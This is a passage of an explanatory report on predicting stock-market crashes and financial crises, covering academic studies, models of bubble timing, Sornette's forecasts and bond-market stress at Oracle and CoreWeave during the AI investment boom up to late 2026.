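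| Feature when the industry qualified | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acceleration (two-year gain minus the first year's gain) | 123 points | 91 points |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year | +9 points | −3 points |
| Companies that had recently issued many new shares | 34% | 22% |
| Extra gain of newer companies over older ones | +5 points | −2 points |
| Price of the whole market relative to ten-year average earnings | 25 | 19 |
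| Companies' accounting value relative to their share price | 0.29 | 0.44 |

A boom was more likely to end in a crash if most of the gain had come recently, if newer companies' shares had risen fastest and if companies were selling many new shares. Heavy trading didn't help to distinguish the booms that crashed from those that didn't, because it was common in both.

Fast sales growth didn't protect against a crash either, though people often cite it to defend a boom. Companies' sales had grown by an average of 29% in the booms that crashed and 23% in those that didn't, a difference small enough to be chance.

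Testing 11 features creates a risk that some will seem to matter by chance. If none of them mattered and they were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a standard 5% test would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The strictest correction that Greenwood and colleagues used divides the permitted error rate by 11. They report that only acceleration passed this corrected test in the American data, even when the permitted rate before division was 10%.

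A more lenient correction allows about one in ten of the apparent discoveries to be false. It ranks the features from the lowest p-value to the highest. A p-value is the chance of seeing so large a difference if the feature didn't matter. The feature ranked k must have a p-value below 10% × k/11. The sixth feature passed, with a p-value of 4.2% against a limit of 5.5%. The seventh, at 32%, was far above its limit.

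Greenwood and colleagues concluded that the evidence meets Fama's standard, because several features helped to predict both crashes and returns. The result is weaker for returns relative to the market. Even after the lenient correction, none of the 11 features predicted these returns in the American data, although seven did in the other countries. An investor in 1999 also wouldn't have known which features would turn out to matter.

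Even a reliable way of predicting crashes wouldn't prove that prices had been irrational. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that investors may sensibly raise their valuation of a new industry as good news arrives, then lower it after disappointing news. A promising but uncertain industry could therefore have both a high price and a high risk of a crash.

### Whole national markets crashed less often

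The risk looks much lower in data on whole countries. Goetzmann (2015), in *Bubble Investing*, studied 41 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014, including some that closed because of war or revolution. He looked for markets that had doubled after inflation, and asked how often they then lost at least half their value:

| Starting point | Cases | Halved in the next year | Halved after five years | Doubled after five years |
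|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Doubled in one year | 58 | 6.9% | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Doubled over three years | 346 | 4.6% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Any year | 3,514 | 2.1% | 8.5% | 16.9% |

When a market doubled in one year, its chance of halving the next year roughly tripled, but was still only about one in fourteen. Markets that had doubled over three years were only slightly more likely than others to have halved five years later. Goetzmann argues that people overestimate the danger because they remember the booms that ended in crashes.

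However, his five-year figures miss some famous crashes because they compare only the first and last year-ends. American shares more than doubled in the three years to the end of 1928. By the end of 1931 they were 60% below that level, but by the end of 1933 they had recovered to 36% below it, so the worst crash in American history doesn't count as a five-year halving.

In 16 of the 58 one-year doublings on Goetzmann's list, or 28%, the market had lost at least half its value at one or more of the next five year-ends. This broader count shows that much of the difference from the industry results comes from the definition of a crash. Goetzmann also required a fall of 50% rather than 40%, and measured it from the end of the boom year rather than from a later peak. There is no matching base rate, so the count doesn't show how much the booms raised the risk.

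National markets should be safer than single industries because some of the industries in them may do well while others collapse. The industry results are the better starting point for assessing technology shares, and Goetzmann's are better for assessing a country's whole market.

The history of a single country is too short to show how much a boom raises the chance of a crash. Between 1792 and 2024, Goetzmann and colleagues found 65 three-year periods in which the American market doubled. Within the next five years, the market doubled again in 7 cases and lost the whole gain in 10. But these periods overlap, so the 10 reversals may all come from one or two historical events. The economists say that precise odds calculated from such counts "should be treated as anecdote, not evidence".

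### Booms financed with debt

None of these studies of share prices examines whether borrowed money paid for the boom. Debt matters more for financial crises than for share-price crashes. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) covers 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It uses a list of crises in which either bank shares fell by more than 30% and many banks failed, or lenders pulled their money out of banks in a panic. The chance of a crisis beginning in any one year was about 4%.

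They placed a country in the "red zone" when credit and asset prices had both grown unusually fast over the past three years. For businesses, this required:

- growth in business debt, relative to the country's yearly output (GDP), in the top fifth of all the observations
- growth in share prices, after inflation, in the top third

In practice, business debt had to rise by about 9 percentage points of GDP, for example from 60% to 69%, while share prices rose by about 30%. The household red zone is defined the same way, but with household debt and house prices.

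The combination was much more dangerous than either part alone. This table gives the chance that a crisis would begin within three years:

| Growth in share prices | Business debt growth in lowest fifth | Middle fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest third | 4% | 4% | 19% |
| Middle third | 4% | 8% | 19% |
| Highest third | 12% | 11% | 45% |

The chance of a crisis was about 7% in normal times, when neither debt nor share prices were growing unusually fast. It was 12% when only share prices had risen quickly, 19% when only debt had, and 45% in the red zone, when both had.

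Greenwood and colleagues think the combination shows that lenders have become too willing to lend. If businesses were borrowing heavily only because they were short of money, their share prices would probably not be soaring. Krishnamurthy and Muir explained narrow spreads before crises in a similar way, although the red zone doesn't use spreads.

### How the risk was spread over the years

The chance that a crisis would follow a business red zone was 13% within one year, 27% within two and 45% within three. These figures are cumulative, so the 45% includes crises that began in the first two years. The hazard rate gives the risk in each year for countries where a crisis has not yet followed.

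There were 75 country-years in the business red zone, where one country in one year counts as one country-year. The percentages correspond to 10 cases with a crisis within one year, 20 within two and 34 within three. The hazard rates are therefore:

- first year: 10/75 = 13%
- second year: (20 − 10)/(75 − 10) = 15%
- third year: (34 − 20)/(75 − 20) = 25%

In normal times, a 7% chance of a crisis over three years equals a steady risk of 1 − 0.93^(1/3), or about 2.4% a year. The annual risk in the red zone was roughly five to ten times as high. But in each of the three years, at least three-quarters of the red-zone countries that had not yet had a crisis still avoided one.

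The jump in the third year may not mean much. It depends on 14 cases instead of 10, and the same crisis can be counted more than once. Denmark was in the red zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had a crisis in 2008, which counts as a third-year case for 2005, a second-year case for 2006 and a first-year case for 2007. The 34 cases come from only 20 crises. By the fourth year the hazard rate had fallen to about 5%, based on two cases.

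A crisis can begin years after the first warning. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. By the three-year standard, the warnings of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms, and anyone who acted on them would have been four or five years early.

### Missed crises and false alarms

A warning system can miss crises or give false alarms, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Greenwood and colleagues compared several versions of theirs. The yellow zone, a looser standard, requires debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

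| Warning | Crises that had a warning in the previous three years | Warnings with a crisis in the next three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Business red zone | 40% | 45% |
| Household red zone | 48% | 37% |
| Either red zone | 64% | 36% |
| Both red zones at once | 16% | 79% |
| Either yellow zone | 82% | 20% |

At least one red zone came before 32 of the 50 crises, or 64%. The yellow zone came before nine more, but four out of five of its warnings were false alarms. A country in both red zones at once was very likely to have a crisis, but that overlap occurred in only 19 country-years, most of them during well-known booms such as Japan's in the late 1980s and Spain's and Iceland's before 2008.

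Being outside the red zone didn't make a country safe. Greenwood (2024), in *Predictable Financial Crises?*, gives the full count for businesses:

| | Crisis within three years | No crisis within three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the red zone | 34 | 41 |
| Outside the red zone | 117 | 1,066 |

A crisis came within three years in 117 of the 1,183 country-years outside the red zone, or about 10%. This is higher than the 7% for normal times because it includes countries where debt or share prices, but not both, had grown quickly. The red zone raised the risk to between four and seven times its usual level, depending on the comparison.

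Whether to prefer missed crises or false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Four years after a red zone that led to a crisis, output was about 9% lower than it would normally have been, while growth after false alarms was close to normal. These figures don't measure the harm a government might do by restricting credit when there was no danger. Suppose a precaution would cost 1% of GDP for two years if no crisis was coming. Greenwood estimates that never acting would be the better policy only if the precaution did very little good, reducing the expected severity of a real crisis by no more than about 2.2%.

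### How far to trust the percentages

The results for industries depend on far fewer than 40 separate events. The 21 American crashes fall into about eight periods. Four of the industries qualified in 1928 and 1929, and five between March 1999 and August 2000. Three of the 19 run-ups without a crash began in the same month, October 1992. If all 40 cases were independent, the margin of error on the 53% crash rate would be about 38% to 67%. The true uncertainty is larger, because industries that boom together often crash together.

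The 53% figure also depends on how one counts. When Greenwood and colleagues used every month in the data and looked only at returns relative to the market, the chance of a crash after a 100% gain was about 35%. They call the two-year period and the 100% threshold somewhat arbitrary. A safer conclusion is that the chance rises from perhaps one in seven to between a third and two-thirds.

The crisis estimates have a similar problem. In 2007 about a third of the countries were in the business red zone, and many of them then had a crisis at nearly the same time. The economists allowed for links between countries and between neighbouring years when calculating their margins of error. The increase in risk was statistically clear over three years but not over one, so the 13% figure for the first year is the least certain.

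Hindsight could also have made the red zone seem a better predictor than it was. The threshold for the top fifth of debt growth was calculated from the whole period, including years that a forecaster in 1985 could not have seen. Greenwood and colleagues checked this by recalculating the thresholds for each year from 1973 onward, using only the data available by that year. With these thresholds, being in the red zone raised the chance of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points instead of 38 for businesses, and by 24 instead of 30 for households.

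They also repeated the analysis with data ending in 2000, to see whether the results depended on the 2008 crisis. The business result hardly changed and the household result became stronger. When they also set the thresholds from pre-2000 data, the results became somewhat weaker, because those thresholds were lower and included milder booms. Two other lists of financial crises gave broadly similar results. Hindsight is therefore unlikely to explain the whole finding, but the sample of crises is still limited.

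Past booms may also be a poor guide to present ones. Greenwood points out that banks must now hold more capital to absorb losses and funds with less debt of their own have taken over some of the lending. Either change could make a crisis less likely after a similar boom. As with recession warnings, some of the false alarms may also have been warnings of crises that governments prevented.

### No credit spreads, and two different events

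The 53% chance of an industry crash is based on share prices and facts about companies, and the 45% chance of a financial crisis is based on the growth of debt and asset prices. Neither study uses credit spreads, so neither figure is evidence that wider spreads predict a collapse. The crisis study's economists say that adding credit spreads would probably have improved their predictions, but that too few countries have long records of them.

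The two percentages also can't be combined or substituted for each other. An industry's shares can crash while banks remain healthy, as internet shares did after 2000, and a banking crisis can begin with house prices and have little to do with any fashionable industry. The 53% applies to AI shares only if they have at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points. Applying the 45% requires knowing how fast all business debt in the country has grown relative to GDP, and heavy borrowing by a few technology companies may be too small a part of that total to put the country in the red zone.

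## Why is the date of a collapse so hard to predict?

After a very large run-up in an industry's shares, the final peak has come anywhere from immediately to almost two years later. More data might narrow that range, but investors can trade on any forecast they believe, and their trades move the price. This makes the date of a collapse much harder to predict reliably than its probability.

### A crash that everyone sees coming

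Suppose everyone knows that a share trading at $100 will fall to $60 on 30 June. Nobody will want to own it overnight on 29 June, so holders will try to sell that day, and the price will drop to $60 a day early. Nobody will then want to own it overnight on 28 June either. The same reasoning, which economists call backward induction, works for every earlier day, so the price falls to about $60 today.

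The argument rules out a date that everyone knows. It doesn't rule out a known probability, even a high one. Suppose investors want an average return of 5% a year and agree that there is a 10% chance of the share falling to $60 within a year. They will still pay $100 today if they expect the price to reach $110 otherwise, because

0.9 × $110 + 0.1 × $60 = $105

If investors then learn that the chance of the fall is really 20%, the average outcome drops to $100 and the share is worth about $95 today. The risk of a crash has doubled, but the price has fallen by only 5%. So it can be true both that about half of the largest American run-ups ended in crashes and that nobody could have known the dates.

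### A bubble that may burst in any year

In 1982 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described a bubble that investors might sensibly hold while knowing that it would burst. Let B be the part of the price above fundamental value, r the yearly return that investors require, and q the chance that the bubble bursts in the next year, which would reduce B to zero. Investors earn r on average if

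(1 − q) × Bₜ₊₁ = (1 + r) × Bₜ

While it lasts, the bubble must therefore grow at a yearly rate of

(1 + r)/(1 − q) − 1

If investors require a 5% return and the bubble has a 10% chance of bursting within a year, it must grow by 1.05/0.9 − 1, or 16.7%, if it doesn't burst. Suppose a share costs $160, of which $60 is bubble. A year later the bubble will be worth $70 with 90% probability and nothing with 10% probability. Its expected value is $63, which is 5% more than $60.

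The extra growth compensates holders for the risk that the bubble bursts. If the yearly chance of bursting were 20%, the bubble would have to grow by 31% a year. A bubble can therefore grow faster because investors think it has become more likely to burst. This is one of the possible reasons Greenwood and colleagues found that accelerating booms were more likely to crash.

Even someone who knew these numbers exactly could say little about the date:

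| Years from now | Chance that the bubble has survived | Its size if it has |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 59% | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 35% | 4.7 times |
| 20 | 12% | 21.8 times |

If a bubble has a 10% chance of bursting each year, a forecaster who wants to be 90% sure of being right has to say it will burst within 22 years. A bubble that has lasted five years isn't overdue, because its chance of bursting in the sixth is still 10%. Blanchard and Watson suggested that the chance might instead depend on the bubble's age or size, according to *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from Australia's central bank. Old bubbles would then be more likely to burst than young ones, but investors still wouldn't know when.

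Many economists doubt that fully rational investors could sustain such a bubble. In *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, Tirole (1982) argued that price bubbles depend on short-sighted traders. Each buyer plans to sell at a profit to someone else, and those plans can't all succeed. The bubble also grows by r a year on average, so if the economy grew more slowly, the bubble would eventually be too large for anyone to buy.

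The start of the bubble is also hard to explain. Sohn and Sornette point out that a rational bubble can't appear after trading in an asset has started, so it must have existed from the first day of trading. If B is zero today, its average value next year must be 1.05 × 0, which is also zero. B can't be negative, because a negative bubble would grow until the share price fell below zero. Since B can't be negative and must average zero, it must be exactly zero. For the same reason, a bubble that has burst completely can never restart.

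The model shows that the date of a collapse can be almost completely uncertain even when the risk is well understood. But it takes the chance of bursting as given and doesn't explain what would make investors sell.

### Traders who don't know how many others know

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) drops the assumption that everyone is rational. In its model, enthusiastic investors believe that a new technology will keep prices rising quickly forever. Professional traders know it won't and together have enough money to end the bubble, but none can do so alone.

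At some unknown moment, the price rises above fundamental value. The professionals notice one after another over a period of w years. A professional who has just noticed could be among the first or the last to notice. The bubble bursts when a fraction k of the professionals have sold, because the enthusiasts can't afford to buy more shares.

A trader who sells just before the fall makes the most money. One who sells much earlier misses large gains, and one who waits too long loses everything the bubble added. Let g be the growth rate of the price, r the safe interest rate and b the bubble's share of the price. The trader should sell once

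h > (g − r)/b

where h is the trader's estimate of the bubble's yearly hazard rate. Waiting a little longer earns an extra g − r if nothing happens and costs b if the bubble bursts. Suppose the price is growing by 30% a year, the safe rate is 5%, and the price would fall by 48% in a burst. The trader should then stay invested until h reaches 0.25/0.48, or about 0.52 a year. That is roughly a 41% chance of a burst within the year, so professionals can rationally hold shares that they think quite likely to crash.

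If the differences between traders are not too large, the bubble's share of the price when it bursts is

b = (g − r) × (1 − e^(−λkw))/λ

Here λ is the yearly rate at which a price that still matches fundamental value starts to exceed it. The 48% in the example comes from setting λ at 0.05, k at one half and w at four years. If fundamental value then grows at the safe rate, events unfold as follows:

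- At the start, the price passes fundamental value and the first professionals notice.
- After two years, half of them know, which is enough to burst the bubble.
- After about two years and seven months, half of them have sold and the price falls by 48%.

Each professional waits about seven months after noticing that the shares are overpriced before selling. When the price falls, about 65% of them have noticed, and the 15% who have noticed but not yet sold take the loss.

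Half the professionals know about the overpricing after two years, but they don't yet know that half know. Abreu and Brunnermeier calculate that learning this would take twice as long, or four years here. Each trader has to guess what the others have noticed, and that uncertainty makes it profitable to wait. If news of the overpricing spread over two years instead of four, the price would fall by only about 24%. If everyone noticed at the same moment, they would race to sell and the bubble would burst immediately, as Brunnermeier explains in lecture slides on the model.

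When opinions vary widely, the professionals never sell in large enough numbers to burst the bubble, and it grows until something else ends it. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that it can't exceed some maximum size.

In the model, the price doesn't react to professional selling until the moment of collapse, whereas real traders would notice some of that selling and learn from it. Abreu and Brunnermeier expect their main results to hold with noisier prices, but they did not prove it. They also assume that all professionals eventually agree that there is a bubble. In practice, many might think the high price is justified, which would make coordinated selling even harder.

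### How a minor event can end a boom

If enough traders want to sell but are waiting for one another, a signal they all see may be enough to start the selling. A disappointing profit report could be that signal, even if it lowers the value of the shares by only 1%. Each trader who sees it expects the others to sell, and so has a good reason to sell immediately. The price might then fall by 40%, with no equally large piece of news to explain it.

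The signal that prompts traders to sell together has to come as a surprise. If traders expected everyone to sell on a known date, each would try to sell slightly earlier, and the date would lose its importance. Forecasters also struggle to tell which surprises will matter. Abreu and Brunnermeier note that traders in American markets reacted strongly to trade figures in the 1980s but largely ignored them in the late 1990s, when they followed the Federal Reserve chairman's statements instead.

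In the model, an attempt to sell together can also fail because too few traders have noticed the overpricing. The price then holds, and the sellers learn that the bubble is younger than they feared. They buy back in, which temporarily makes the bubble stronger than before. A sudden fall in prices can likewise lead to either a collapse or a rebound.

A jump in credit spreads could act as a signal for investors to sell together, whether or not lenders have learned anything new about defaults. It could also fail to set off a wave of selling. American technology shares rose much further after the credit scare of 1998, as one would expect if investors had concluded that others were not ready to sell. But interest rate cuts and good economic news could also explain the rise, so 1998 is a weak test of the model.

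### The cost of betting against a bubble

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later to return to the lender. If the price falls from $100 to $60, the investor makes $40, less fees. If it first rises to $213, as $100 of computer hardware shares did after their run-up in 1999, the investor is down $113 and must find more money to keep the bet open. An investor who runs out of money has to close the bet at a loss, even if the price later falls as predicted.

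Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, add that holding such a bet continually costs money, so traders delay it if they are unsure when others will join them. Professional managers also have to keep their clients, who can't easily tell a manager who is early from one who is wrong. Many clients withdraw their money after a few bad quarters.

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, studied what well-informed investors did, using quarterly reports of share holdings from 53 hedge fund managers between 1998 and 2000. Technology shares were a larger part of these managers' portfolios than of the whole market. The managers' exposure relative to the market peaked in September 1999, about six months before prices did.

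Brunnermeier and Nagel found that a portfolio copying the managers' technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. The managers tended to sell individual shares before they fell and move into others that were still rising. This suggests that they were not simply fooled by the boom.

The reports don't include short positions, so the managers could also have been betting against the same industry. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked this using the funds' returns, which moved as though there were no such bets. They call their study mainly descriptive because it covers one bubble and a few dozen managers. Even the largest hedge funds rarely had more than $20 billion, while Nasdaq shares were worth over $5 trillion in 1999, so no single fund could have brought prices down.

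Two large funds show how hard it was to time the collapse of technology shares. Tiger Management had the least exposure to these shares among the large funds, and closed before the bubble burst because its returns lagged. Stanley Druckenmiller of the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund thought the shares were overpriced but expected the boom to last longer. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses.

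Evidence on a wider group of investors also fits the idea that they delay selling and then sell suddenly. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) reports that, until March 2000, institutions bought more of the new supply of technology shares than individuals did. Many institutions then sold at about the same time, while individuals bought faster. But institutions reacting to the same bad news would also have sold together, so the pattern doesn't show that they had been waiting for each other.

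### Shiller's warning of December 1996

In early December 1996 Robert Shiller and the economist John Campbell told the Federal Reserve's board that American share prices were very high compared with companies' long-run earnings. Two days later the board's chairman, Alan Greenspan, asked in a speech how one could know when "irrational exuberance" had raised prices too far. Stanford GSB (2005), the university's business school, credits Greenspan with coining the phrase. The approximate closing values of the S&P 500 afterwards were:

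| Date | S&P 500 | Change since the warning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early December 1996 | 750 | – |
| 24 March 2000 | 1,527 | +104% |
| 9 October 2002 | 777 | +4% |
| 9 October 2007 | 1,565 | +109% |
| 9 March 2009 | 677 | −10% |

The concern was reasonable. By October 2002 investors had lost almost all their gains since the warning, apart from dividends. Someone who sold in 1996, earned interest for six years and bought back near the bottom would probably have come out ahead. But they would first have had to watch the market double, and they would have had to wait until 2009 to buy back at a lower price than in 1996.

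The delay is only weak evidence against Shiller's view. Suppose there was a bubble in December 1996 with a 10% chance of bursting each year. It would have had a 71% chance of lasting until March 2000. Even with a 30% yearly chance, it would have had a 31% chance of lasting that long.

High valuations gave Shiller reason to expect poor returns over many years, but no way to judge whether the collapse would begin in 1997 or 2000. Fama's complaint that prices doubled before they fell is a fair objection to using the warning to decide when to sell, but a weaker one to the claim that shares were expensive.

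### Forecasts that change the outcome

A warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a company has to repay $10 billion of bonds next year, and analysts warn that lenders may refuse to refinance them. The company sells new bonds now, at a higher yield, while it still can. It then gets through the next year safely, and the analysts seem to have been wrong.

The company might also cut its spending, for example by cancelling half its planned data centres. It would then need to borrow less, which makes default less likely, but its suppliers would lose orders. The cut can therefore make a warning about the company's bonds less accurate and a warning about the industry's shares more accurate.

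Warnings can also make a collapse happen sooner. If lenders believe a company won't be able to borrow next month, they may refuse to lend today, and the company may fail when it could have survived with their support. Whether a warning prevents a collapse or causes one depends on who acts first and how much time the borrower has.

Central banks add another uncertainty, because a forecaster has to predict both the danger and the official response. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a severe credit shortage that would cause a crash, a 50% chance that the central bank would step in, and an 80% chance that doing so would work. The chance of a crash is then

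40% × (1 − 50% × 80%) = 24%

If the forecaster becomes certain that the central bank will intervene, the forecast probability of a collapse drops to 8%, although the underlying danger hasn't changed. The Federal Reserve's intervention in 2020 quickly reversed a widening of spreads. But if lenders come to rely on rescues, they may lend more freely, which may prolong the boom and leave more debt behind.

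This makes forecasting records hard to judge, because a forecaster whose predicted crash didn't happen may have helped prevent it. As with the tariff pause of 2025, that claim needs evidence that the crash was otherwise likely. Many warnings have no such effect. Greenspan's speech was a very prominent warning, but share prices kept rising for more than three years after it.

### A test for explosive prices

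Economists have also looked for signs of a bubble in prices themselves. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, use the price-dividend ratio, which is the price of shares divided by their yearly dividends. In a bubble it should tend to grow faster the higher it gets. To test for this, they estimate

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + earlier changes + εₜ

where yₜ is the ratio in month t and Δyₜ is its change since the previous month. As before, ε is the unexplained part. If β is zero, the ratio wanders without a tendency to speed up. If β is clearly positive, the ratio is explosive.

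For each month, they run this calculation on many stretches of data that end in that month but start at different times. They compare the strongest result with a critical value based on what chance alone would produce. They date the start of a bubble to when the result rises above that value, and the end to when it falls back below. Using many starting points helps because an earlier boom and collapse in the data can hide a new boom.

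Phillips and colleagues applied the test to the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010. These are some of the longer episodes it identified:

| Episode | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Boom before the 1929 crash | November 1928 | September 1929 |
| Post-war boom | September 1954 | April 1956 |
| Boom before the October 1987 crash | March 1986 | September 1987 |
| Dot-com boom | July 1995 | August 2001 |
| Subprime mortgage crisis | October 2008 | April 2009 |

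The test would have given a warning in July 1995, almost five years before the S&P 500 peaked. An older version put the start of the episode in July 1997. The newer test put the end in August 2001, 17 months after the peak. The start dates are useful for recognising a boom in progress, but the test does not predict when the boom will end.

A warning doesn't always mean that prices are too high. The last episode took place during a crash, because prices can also fall explosively. The boom of 1954–56 didn't lead to a fall of 40%. Even if the ratio had always wandered at random, the result would have been above the critical value in about 5% of the months tested, or roughly 80. A rule that ignores short episodes would remove some of these false alarms.

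Phillips and colleagues also acknowledge that changes in fundamental value can set off the test. If dividends will grow by 5% a year and investors gradually lower their required return from 9% to 8% and then 7%, the correct price rises from 25 times next year's dividend to 33 times and then 50 times. The price-dividend ratio accelerates even though there is no bubble.

### Sornette's dated forecasts

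The physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues have tried to forecast the end itself. They argue that investors copy one another, so rising prices attract buyers who push them up further. The price then grows at an increasing rate, with waves that become shorter as the end approaches. Their log-periodic model describes this as

ln P = A + B|t − t꜀|^α + C|t − t꜀|^α cos(ω ln|t − t꜀| + φ)

where P is the price, t is time and t꜀ is the most likely end of the bubble. The computer chooses the seven unknown values that best fit past prices, including t꜀. If ω is about 9, each wave lasts half as long as the one before. Peaks that came eight and then four months apart would be followed by gaps of two months, one month and so on, which add up to an end four months after the latest peak.

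In the model, a crash at that date is not certain, so the most direct form of the backward-induction argument doesn't apply. *Market bubbles and crashes* (2008), a paper from the same research group, estimates that about a third of bubbles end smoothly. But if traders came to trust the predicted dates, they would sell beforehand and the pattern would change.

Sornette's group deserves credit for testing the model in public. In November 2009 they began to write sealed forecasts and publish a digital fingerprint of each, a code that would have revealed any later change. They opened the forecasts six months later, whether or not they had succeeded. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, gave these results for the first four:

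| Asset | Period with a 60% chance of containing the end | Largest later fall | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October – 29 November 2009 | 11% | Success |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 – 16 January 2010 | 0.7% | Had already ended |
| Gold | 5 November 2009 – 25 February 2010 | 13% | Success |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 – 16 March 2010 | 12% | Unclear |

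None of these falls was close to a crash. The group counted a "change of regime" as a success, which could mean only that prices had stopped rising quickly. Brazil's 11% fall came about two weeks after even the wider, 90% forecast window had ended. Gold soon recovered, and by September 2011 it cost over 50% more than at its December 2009 peak. Sornette and colleagues said they were looking for moderate bubbles because great crashes are too rare to test a model on. They also admitted that they had not precisely defined success beforehand, which left room to judge the forecasts generously.

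In a larger third round, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* on 11 November 2010 and gave end dates for 25. They opened the forecasts in May 2011 and gave at least 15 of the 25 dates the best of three marks, using a score they called "somewhat subjective". But about 20 of the 25 assets had fallen sharply within three days of the last prices used in the forecasts, so one dip across many markets could account for much of the success.

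The marks also look generous given later prices. The group gave its best mark to the forecast for the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, yet the index was about 10% higher when they opened the forecasts than when they made them. They gave the middle mark to the silver forecast, which put the end of the bubble between 8 and 29 November with 90% probability. Silver kept rising until late April and gained more than 50%.

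Later results have been better. *Dissection of Bitcoin's Multiscale Bubble History from January 2012 to February 2018* (2018) cites an advance warning about Bitcoin that the group published on 1 December 2017, about two weeks before the price peaked and then fell by more than 80%. Judging the method fairly would also require counting similar warnings that were not followed by a crash.

The model's dates can be unstable even close to a peak. *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast* (2016) fitted it to Shanghai share prices up to 12 June 2015, the day they peaked. The best fit put the end at 7 July, and an almost equally good one put it at 18 June. Both were fairly close, but the researchers already knew the date of the peak when they chose the data. *Financial LPPL Bubbles with Mean-Reverting Noise in the Frequency Domain* (2010) explains that the waves in the model are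 faint compared with ordinary price movements, and that this problem may get worse as the bubble develops.

The economists Thomas Lux and J. Barkley Rosser criticised the group for failed forecasts, especially a 2002 forecast that extended a falling market's pattern into the future. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction* (2009) replies that forecasting the course of a fall differs from forecasting the end of a bubble, and that the group had predicted the ends of two Chinese bubbles. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the doubts about the sealed forecasts, which were about the ends of bubbles. A stronger test would set the size of the fall and the dates beforehand, then compare the results with forecasts based only on each asset's usual volatility.

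## What did bond markets say about the AI boom in late 2026?

In the autumn of 2025, technology companies that had paid for their AI data centres mostly out of profits began to borrow heavily. Over the next year the price of insuring Oracle's debt rose almost fivefold. The price alone doesn't show why it rose, or whether other borrowers were in similar trouble.

### Oracle's debt up to July 2026

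Investors were eager to lend at first, ordering four times as many bonds as Meta offered in late October 2025. About two weeks later, Axios' *Investors sour on Big Tech debt amid AI arms race* reported that Oracle's five-year CDS had reached 80 basis points, the highest in about two years. One of Oracle's 30-year bonds had fallen roughly 8% since October, to 65 cents on the dollar. The bond must have traded at about 71 cents in October, so most of the discount was already there, probably because market yields had risen since Oracle first sold it.

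Oracle had weaker credit ratings than Microsoft or Alphabet, and much of its expected income depended on one customer, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI had originally agreed to buy more than $300 billion of computing from Oracle, according to *AI丨甲骨文信用風險指標升至新高 股價瀉逾9%* in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞. Oracle had to build the data centres before it could collect most of that money. In December 2025 it raised its planned spending for the year ending May 2026 to about $50 billion, $15 billion more than it had forecast in September. Its shares fell 11% in a day, Fortune (2025) reported, leaving them about 40% below their September record.

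By then the price of Oracle's credit default swaps had passed 125 basis points. According to TechSpot's *Oracle's credit risk is spiking*, two credit analysts thought it might approach 200 if Oracle kept saying little about how it would pay for its plans. The record was 198, set in 2008.

Oracle said on 1 February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by selling bonds and shares, and that a single bond sale would cover all its borrowing. It sold $25 billion of bonds the next day. Bank of America's analysts welcomed the clarity, according to *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues* (Lichtenberg and Roytburg, 2026). The spreads on Meta's bonds narrowed by about 3 basis points. Oracle's shares rose about 2%, then fell after the company posted a message defending OpenAI's ability to pay its bills.

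The relief had ended by 27 March, when Oracle's CDS closed at 198.18 basis points, as 赵 later reported in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. This was close to the 200 that analysts had forecast, even though Oracle had supplied the missing details, so a lack of information can't have been the whole problem.

In July S&P cut Oracle's rating to one step above junk, saying it had repeatedly underestimated how much Oracle would have to spend upfront on AI. A Chinese company then released Kimi K3, a model that investors feared would compete with OpenAI's products. The price of Oracle's CDS set another record on 17 July and kept rising.

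### CoreWeave and the autumn sell-off

CoreWeave, a heavily indebted company that rents out AI computing power, came under much greater pressure. On 14 October 2026 its bonds fell for a second day and their yields passed 15% (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). The ten-year government yield was a little above 5%, so CoreWeave's spread was around 1,000 basis points. Its shares fell about 15.5% the same day.

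If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed in a default, a spread of 1,000 basis points implies a 57% chance of default within five years. As with Oracle, the real chance is probably lower, because lenders also want a reward for bearing risk. But a company that has to replace old loans with new ones at 15% may get into trouble partly because lenders expect it to. Each $1 billion it refinances at 15% instead of 9% adds $60 million to its annual interest bill.

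Phillips and Peck found no clear trigger for the October sell-off. Inflation had come in higher than expected that morning, which raised government yields and may have hurt corporate bonds too. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally" when a company is building a new kind of technology.

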